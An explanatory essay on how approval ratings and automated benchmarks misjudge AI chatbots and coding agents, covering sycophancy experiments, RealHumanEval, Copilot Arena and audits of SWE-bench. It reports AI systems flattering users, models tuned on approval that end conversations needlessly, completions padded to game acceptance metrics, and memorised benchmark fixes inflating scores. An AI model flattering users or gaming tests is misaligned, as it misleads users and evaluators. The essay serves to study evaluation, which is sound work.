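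The experiments had no neutral condition. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and condemnation, and it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no chatbot. The main outcomes were also stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants made peace.

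In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable or to be strongly agreeable, and with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. On general knowledge questions without such pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%.

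The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary version. The accuracy-first version also scored lower for respect and trust. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their own emails. The final emails, graded by a language model, showed no detectable difference in quality, although the task may have been too easy to reveal one. The accuracy-first instructions probably changed the chatbot's warmth as well as how often it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effects of the two. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results do not show people choosing false answers over true ones.

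Ratings can also miss differences between chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and rated both equally high for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. One participant with a mistaken theory gave the less sycophantic chatbot a lower rating for reliability and still believed its diagnosis was wrong.

The largest test of decisions found evidence to the contrary. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations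 it raised supported the user's leaning.

People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after an ordinary chat than without one, whereas they should end up further apart if flattery entrenches people. Their final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the gap was 0.22 smaller after the ordinary chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chat also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, for which 77% of considerations were supportive, the gap was about the same as without a chat. People rated this chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales.

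These findings are compatible if approval falls when a chatbot disagrees with people but stops rising once it is agreeable enough. Naveed and Fain likewise found no gain in ratings from making the ordinary model more sycophantic. As for harm, a chatbot with accurate information about how a lottery or a tax schedule works can provide it along with flattery, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may do more damage in conflicts and politics than in most of their tasks.

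### The case for user feedback

OpenAI did not abandon thumbs data, which it called "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback helped to expose the faulty update within days. On this view, the mistake was to give approval too much weight. In the invented example, the frank answer scores higher as long as user ratings make up less than 40% of the weight.

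*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the weight given to user approval in training. The researchers trained a model to predict when users would give an answer a "Love" reaction, used the prediction as one of the reward signals, and ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. A moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%. A heavy weight raised it by 28%, but that version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The test measured approval, and the signal seemed mainly to affect the model's personality, so the results do not show that the moderate version gave more accurate answers or better advice. To find a safe weight, a developer needs a measure other than the one it is training on.

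In its first account, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help when a bad answer causes trouble that the user later notices, such as a software bug that comes back. It may help less with personal advice, because someone who loses a friend after never apologising may not connect the loss to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated their likelihood of returning to the flattering chatbot 13% higher, so a company that counted return visits as satisfaction could still reward flattery.

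Another option is to use better raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest a selected pool of trained people with an incentive to be accurate, or several raters per answer with careful methods of combining their verdicts. But training and incentives may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience, practised on warm-up examples and earned a bonus for correct verdicts, yet they still accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained on approval.

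## RealHumanEval: benchmark scores, approval and speed in one experiment

In programming, unlike in personal advice, researchers can check users' approval against their performance by timing the work and testing the result. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared coding assistants' benchmark scores with how much programmers liked the same assistants and how fast they worked with them. The models are long out of date, but experiments that measure all three together are rare.

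### The experiment

The researchers built a web-based code editor and recruited programmers through university mailing lists and social media. The study had 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students. Each person had 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as possible and could skip a task after ten minutes.

A control group of 39 people had no assistant. Three groups had autocomplete, in which the model suggests code when the programmer pauses, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. One group used Meta's coding model CodeLlama-7b, another used the larger CodeLlama-34b, and the third used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Four other groups had a chat window beside the editor. Three of them used chat versions of the same models, and the fourth used GPT-4o. The seven groups with an assistant each had about 25 to 35 people.

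Nine of the 17 tasks were algorithmic puzzles, and eight of those came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short, interview-style problems. Four involved editing or completing existing code, such as the parts of a login system that add users and change passwords. The other four involved reshaping or analysing tables of data. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. The assistants did not receive the task descriptions, so participants had to convey what they wanted, as they would at work.

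### Benchmark scores and speed

People without an assistant took an average of 400 seconds per task. With autocomplete and chat combined, GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, CodeLlama-34b saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, while CodeLlama-7b added 10. Only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between groups, perhaps because people had time for only 3.6 tasks on average.

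Users worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, further benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit.

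That is plausible, because a better model does not shorten the time a programmer spends reading the task and deciding what to ask for. But the two intervals overlap so much that both steps could have produced the same gain, say 15%.

The benefit also seemed to depend on the kind of task. Assistants cut the time for data tasks by 26.3% and for editing tasks by 17.1%, but people using them took 11.4% longer on algorithmic puzzles, the kind of problem that HumanEval contains. The researchers had deliberately included some puzzles that GPT-3.5 could not solve, which may partly explain the slowdown.

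### Approval and speed

Mozannar and colleagues measured approval by the share of suggestions that people accepted and by a helpfulness rating at the end.

| Model | Time saved per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | −10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b came second for speed and last for approval. Participants also copied code from just 27% of its chat version's messages, compared with 29% for CodeLlama-7b and 35% for GPT-3.5.

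Participants' comments suggest two reasons. In the autocomplete groups, 54% of the comments about CodeLlama-34b mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. For example, it suggested importing packages that the program had already imported, and one suggestion switched to Korean partway through. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models, and one participant sometimes found it faster to work from memory. These faults are annoying, but they don't necessarily waste much time, since a programmer can dismiss a useless suggestion in a moment and a good one may save minutes.

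Participants could request a suggestion with a keyboard shortcut, and they were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a requested suggestion than one that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, they seemed to prefer CodeLlama-34b's to CodeLlama-7b's. Acceptance rates therefore depend on both the quality of the model and when its suggestions appear.

### Do preferences really fail to track performance?

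Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences "do not correlate with their actual performance", but three models are too few to support such a general claim. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Here it is 0.5, because GPT-3.5 ranked first on every measure and only the two CodeLlama models swapped places.

Even that reversal is uncertain. The difference between the 5% and 9% acceptance rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and neither were the differences in copying from chat. The time saved with CodeLlama-34b, compared with no assistant, was also not significant (p = 0.12). In addition, the acceptance rates cover only autocomplete, while the speed results cover autocomplete and chat combined. The researchers had planned for 50 people per group, but combined the two forms of assistance after recruiting only about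 30.

The chat version of GPT-4o had the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9 against 6.3 for GPT-3.5, without a significant difference in speed. This result is inconclusive because the researchers added GPT-4o after the main experiment, when OpenAI released it, so they did not assign its users at random alongside the others. The GPT-4o users may have differed from the others in skill or in what they expected of an assistant.

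The comparison between chat and autocomplete is better evidence that one form of assistance can get higher approval than another without making people work faster. Participants rated chat significantly more helpful, but people using the same model worked at about the same speed with either.

### Accepted code and kept code

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. This persistence rate matched the speed results better than the acceptance rate did, probably because a minute gives the programmer time to read the code carefully or run it.

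But persistence can mislead when people accept few suggestions, because they may be accepting only the best. Suppose programmers accept 5% of one model's suggestions and keep 80% of those, but accept 9% of another's and keep 50% of those. The first model has the higher persistence rate, but programmers keep more of the second model's suggestions, 4.5 of every hundred shown compared with 4.

An earlier study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), found acceptance more informative than persistence, but about how productive people felt. It compared survey answers from more than 2,000 users of GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete assistant, with their usage records. Acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with felt productivity, higher than any measure of persistence over periods from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but it explained only about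 6% of the variation between people. Mozannar and colleagues also found that acceptance went with perceived helpfulness, so it may be a fair guide to how useful an assistant feels. Felt speed can differ from actual speed, a gap that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, later examined in a trial of experienced developers.

The definition of acceptance can change the result considerably. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports an acceptance rate of 65.9%, which falls to 49.1% if suggestions that users then deleted or heavily edited no longer count as accepted. Another option is to measure how much code the assistant contributes. The main metric in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) is the number of characters that completions insert divided by all the characters written, so one accepted suggestion of ten lines counts for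 more than several single words.

Developers of coding assistants have run into Goodhart's law. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and retain. During training, an early version of a newer model instead learned to write overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

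### Copilot Arena: votes inside the editor

Participants in RealHumanEval worked on set tasks, so their preferences may not match those of people doing their own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension of the same name for the code editor VS Code, which collects votes during ordinary programming. The extension shows completions from two models, one above the other, and users vote by accepting the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers converted these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does.

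If the programmer ignores both completions and keeps typing, neither model loses, so the ratings exclude most of the 4.5 million suggestions that the extension served.

The ranking correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard, but at no more than 0.1 with any of three coding benchmarks. Smaller models in particular tended to do better on the benchmarks than in the votes. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work their users did. Only 18% of it was algorithmic problems, and half of the requests came with more than about 1,600 characters of existing code. Of 90 win rates, 28 differed by more than 16 percentage points between algorithmic problems and work on websites and servers, while only 6 differed that much between Python and other programming languages.

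These differences are suggestive, but chance could explain some of them. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.62 is not clearly different from zero, and dividing the votes by type of work leaves few for each pair of models.

Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. The extension places the models at random, so this position effect doesn't systematically favour any of them, but it makes many votes less informative. In early data from Arena, users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions 86.7% of the time when they were on top and 23.4% when they were on the bottom, compared with 85% and 12.8% for Gemini Flash. Nearly all the difference between the models came from cases where users passed over the top completion, which was the easier choice.

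Copilot Arena also hides most of the effect of latency, the time a user waits for a suggestion. It shows both suggestions only when both are ready, so users don't see the faster model's first. On an early leaderboard in LMArena's blog post *Copilot Arena*, the two slowest models, each with a median latency of more than two seconds, ranked first and second. The fastest, Gemini Flash, took 0.55 seconds and ranked eighth of nine.

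However, the longer a pair of completions took, the less likely users were to accept either one. Chi and colleagues therefore began choosing faster pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. In an ordinary assistant that shows one suggestion at a time, a slow model would lose some acceptances it keeps in Copilot Arena. A company choosing a model for its editor needs to account for that loss as well as the rating.

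Ranking each new model by votes is expensive, so some of the same researchers turned real requests into a benchmark. For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected requests to change existing code, some as brief as "fix this" or a pasted error message. They wrote tests for 109 of about 470 interesting and challenging requests, and dropped requests whose purpose remained too ambiguous. Even a benchmark drawn from real work can therefore leave out much of what people ask for.

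### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no replication of RealHumanEval with models from 2025 or 2026. Two later studies cover parts of the same question.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave professional tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 models or none. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by about 8%. Models trained with more computing power produced better output on their own, but the quality of what people produced with the models' help stayed flat. This fits the idea that benchmark gains shrink when a person does part of the work, although none of the participants worked as programmers in the experiment.

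The nearest test for programmers came when a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days.

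Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Across five other model upgrades in 2026, it changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%. The newer models had scored 5 to 18 points higher than the older ones on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do.

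The merge rate had little room to rise, since developers who upgraded were already merging about 95% of their pull requests. In a sample of 2,019, developers had done 95% of the merging themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore records the programmer's own decision to accept the code, much as pressing Tab does. Hua also checked whether merged changes persisted, and found that access to Fable 5 made no detectable difference to how often developers reversed them within 30 days. The data do not include working time, so developers may have finished the same pull requests faster with the better model.

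## SWE-bench: automated tests and the judgment of maintainers

In most of the merges in Hua's data, programmers accepted code from their own agents. Established open-source projects are stricter, with maintainers who review each pull request and decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench, the best-known family of software engineering benchmarks, takes its tasks from such projects but judges patches with automated tests instead of maintainer review. In 2026, METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed those tests, and OpenAI examined the tests themselves.

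### From a repository issue to a hidden test

A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes, and an issue is a bug report or feature request that someone files there. In one issue for Django, a framework for building websites, someone reported that the login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The fix added a check that stops the login code before the query if the username or password is missing.

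A fix like this can become a benchmark task. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

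The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix. It doesn't see that fix or the tests, which is why people call them hidden tests. After the model submits a patch, software applies it to the code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is gone. The regression tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, check that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if every test passes. A typical task has about 50 regression tests, but in 60% of tasks only one test checks the fix.

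The tasks come from real work, but the tests were written to check one particular change, not to describe every acceptable solution. They can therefore fail an acceptable solution or pass an unacceptable one.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers looked for tests that were too specific, issues that were too vague and test environments that didn't work reliably. All of these cause false fails, so the review offered less protection against false passes.

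Scores rose quickly. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, and in June Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Most of the rise reflects better models, but part of it comes from Verified's easier tasks and from better harnesses.

### METR's review by maintainers

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass the benchmark's tests. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing framework pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the full set.

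The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to look for false fails. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when someone reported the issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

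The maintainers reviewed the patches without knowing which came from a model. The patches included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human fixes. They rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned small matters on which reviewers differ.

METR adjusted the models' results by dividing them by the 68%. Suppose the maintainers accept 34 of a model's 100 patches. They would have accepted only about 68 of 100 human patches that were good enough to merge, so the model scores 34/68, or 50%. This is the usual correction for a grader's errors, and it assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject 32% of good ones.

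After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been merged, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge.

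The baseline is the least reliable number in this calculation. It comes from only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 80%, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. The maintainers may also have recognised some human fixes from their own projects, which would make the baseline too high, but no plausible baseline removes the gap.

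### Reasons for rejection

A maintainer could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Failure to solve the problem and poor code were both common enough to matter. Someone who cares only whether the software works might accept many of the poorly written patches, but those that failed to solve the problem are false passes by any standard.

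The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting patches accepted, but many of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. A pass rate hides most of these differences because a patch that passes the tests counts the same whether it only needs tidying or doesn't work.

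METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to a merge. This reduced the gap before normalisation from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of that gap came from patches that were nearly ready.

### Level and trend

The gap appeared in every project, but its size varied. METR also compared how fast the two scores rose from one model release to the next.

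| Patches compared | Average gap (points) | How much faster test scores rose (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 | 9.6 (standard error 5.5) |
| Only models that led at their release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The evidence that test scores are too high is strong, but the evidence that they also rise too fast is weak. The trend is based on five models and is not statistically significant when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark. In scikit-learn, the trend is reversed. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may reflect the reviewers' standards as much as the projects themselves.

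METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. This sevenfold difference looks larger than the 24-point difference because most of the tasks are short, and a modest change in success rate changes the estimate a lot. METR thinks the tests do overstate the time horizon but draws no conclusion about how horizons change over time.

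### Limits of the comparison

The models had one attempt each and no feedback. In an open-source project, a contributor usually discusses requested changes with the maintainers and sends a better version. Many of the human fixes had gone through such revisions before being merged, so the study often compared models' first drafts with people's final ones. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions, including a project's style rules, might have prevented many of the rejections.

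Unlike ordinary reviewers, the maintainers also had no continuous integration, the automated checks that run on each pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them not to penalise missing tests, which favoured the models. All the patches came from one harness, and the newest model dates from late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a comment by Joel Becker, one of the researchers, that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. He may well be right about how soon models reach a given standard. But a grader that can't tell a mergeable patch from an unmergeable one keeps that fault as patches improve, although it matters less if fewer of them are bad.

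METR connects the result with its earlier trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The slowdown is slightly less surprising if half the patches that pass the tests need further work.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A few weeks before METR's study, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that reject correct patches and to contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training.

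To find unfair tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requested diagrams that show the types of variables. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails before the tests run.

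In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task didn't ask for. For example, a pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with one function, and its tests checked all three, but the task described only the last. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two.

Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit are all sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the fix behind every one. But a merge shows only that the human solution was acceptable, and the tests that came with that solution can still fail other good ones.

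In its search for false fails, METR found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues among the 31 failed patches its maintainers reviewed. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could fail a good patch, while METR counted good patches that had actually failed, and a model may submit a bad patch to an unfair task. OpenAI also chose tasks on which a model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample, and reviewers who reject a third of merged human fixes will miss some valid patches.

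To test for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task and its solution, and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. A model judge rated the answers, and another checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given part of one sentence from the Django issue about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the human fix had added. Given only the task's identification number, Gemini reproduced another Django fix in detail.

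OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model had memorized, so the effect of memorization on scores is unknown. Its best evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem statement did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included memorized information that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

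Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, failing about 22 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called extremely difficult or impossible. That is hard to explain unless it did something like remembering the fixes or guessing names that fit the project's conventions, and it may have done both.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed it to address several of these faults. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the average human solution changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. To limit contamination, the researchers took public code only from projects with strict licences that discourage companies from training on it, and bought private code from start-ups. They published 731 tasks and kept 858 secret for a later check.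 For the remaining 276, which are based on private code, they publish only the scores.

To prevent false fails, each task also comes with a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes that the model must create. A rule like this would have prevented the false fail in the pylint task.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Some of that rise may come from changes in the setup, because Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already available in September 2025. Scores were much lower on the private code, where GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the tasks, compared with 41.8% of the public ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of company codebases, but a model that had seen the public code in training would show a similar drop.

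OpenAI then audited Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated screen that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. Agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

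### False fails and false passes in one score

Three of the four kinds of flaw in Pro mostly cause false fails. Some tests require details that the task doesn't specify, some prompts omit requirements that the tests check, and some prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, causes false passes. The engineers chose it as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents and researcher in 4.1%. The true share may be higher, because the automated screen drew on records of failed attempts, which don't include bad patches that passed.

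To see how these flaws combine, suppose that 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have sound tests, 20 have tests that require a function name the task doesn't state, and 10 have tests so weak that any patch passes. Suppose also that a model can properly solve 60% of each kind.

| Tests | Tasks | Properly solved | Passes | Passes if the model remembers the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
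| Too strict | 20 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Too weak | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 52 | 64 |

The model scores 52%, only 8 points below its true success rate, but the tests gave the wrong result for 16 of its patches, failing 12 correct ones and passing 4 incorrect ones. A later version that had seen the function names in training would score 64% without being any better at programming. A perfect programmer who didn't know the names would score 80%, so a higher score would be a sign of leaked information or lucky guesses.

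The same reasoning applies roughly to the real scores on Pro. The engineers found no serious flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, and weak tests were the main flaw in another 9.4%. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 5 points from tasks that the engineers considered unfair. The figure is nearly 4 points by the agents' count. Either the models had information that the tasks didn't give them, or some tasks were fairer than the reviewers thought.

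Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, audited individual verdicts on Pro and reported 8% false passes and 25% false fails. These appear to be shares of all the attempts it reviewed, since VentureBeat gives the total as roughly one-third. If so, a model that passed 50 of 100 tasks would have solved 67, because 8 of its passes would be wrong and 25 of its failed patches would be correct.

OpenAI and Datacurve found many scores that were too low, while METR found that scores were too high. They disagree mostly because they applied different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a patch did what the task described, and METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept the code into their project and maintain it. Correcting every unfair test would raise the scores, which could overstate performance even more by the maintainers' standard.

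### Benchmarks that grade for merging

OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, follows this approach. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in 91 repositories, all written from scratch so that no solution exists online. The benchmark's graders check what the finished program does, not how the code is arranged. This should reduce contamination and the number of correct solutions that fail, but the tests still can't detect working code that no maintainer would want.

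FrontierCode also tries to grade whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's findings as a reason for building it. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed blockers, which are faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious faults that only lower the score. A patch with any blocker scores zero.

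Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files a patch may change. The agent's own tests are also run on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the bug. If a good solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit it. A model judge grades style and design.

One task is to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program issues one. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so no test of behaviour would catch the difference. The maintainer made this a blocker because if somebody later changed where the helper sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go there. The objection is partly a preference, but it matters because the maintainer will have to maintain the code.

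The first version of FrontierCode, released in June 2026, had 150 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50, compared with 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and more blockers.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
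| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A score of 45.5% is an average of weighted marks, not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch without blockers can still lose marks. The share of patches with no blocker must be at least as high as the score.

The prompts are also less detailed than those of earlier benchmarks. Deng and colleagues had added requirements to make their tests fair, but few real requests spell out so much. Cognition gives the agent a short description and the project's guidelines, and expects it to work out the rest. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough agent should fix both. Shorter prompts bring back the risk, though, that a grader enforces something the agent couldn't reasonably have known. To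 guard against this, Cognition has each author write a valid alternative solution and see whether it passes.

Cognition reports that its benchmark has 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, although elsewhere in the same post it uses the figure for both false passes and false failures. It also says that maintainers would approve any patch that meets its criteria. This is plausible because maintainers wrote the criteria, but Cognition reports no test in which other maintainers reviewed the patches without seeing the scores. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of fixes that their own projects had merged, which suggests that a second maintainer would often disagree with the first.

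Cognition's own quality control also shows that merged code is an imperfect standard, even for the tasks that maintainers know best. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged code. In one case an agent discovered a security hole.

The newer benchmarks don't always rank models the same way. GPT-5.5 led its nearest competitor by sixteen points on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. But on FrontierCode's hardest tasks it scored 6.3%, less than half of Opus 4.8's score. The comparison is loose, because the two benchmarks use different harnesses and may not have covered the same models. Still, a team's choice of agent could depend on which benchmark it consults.

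### Merges in real projects

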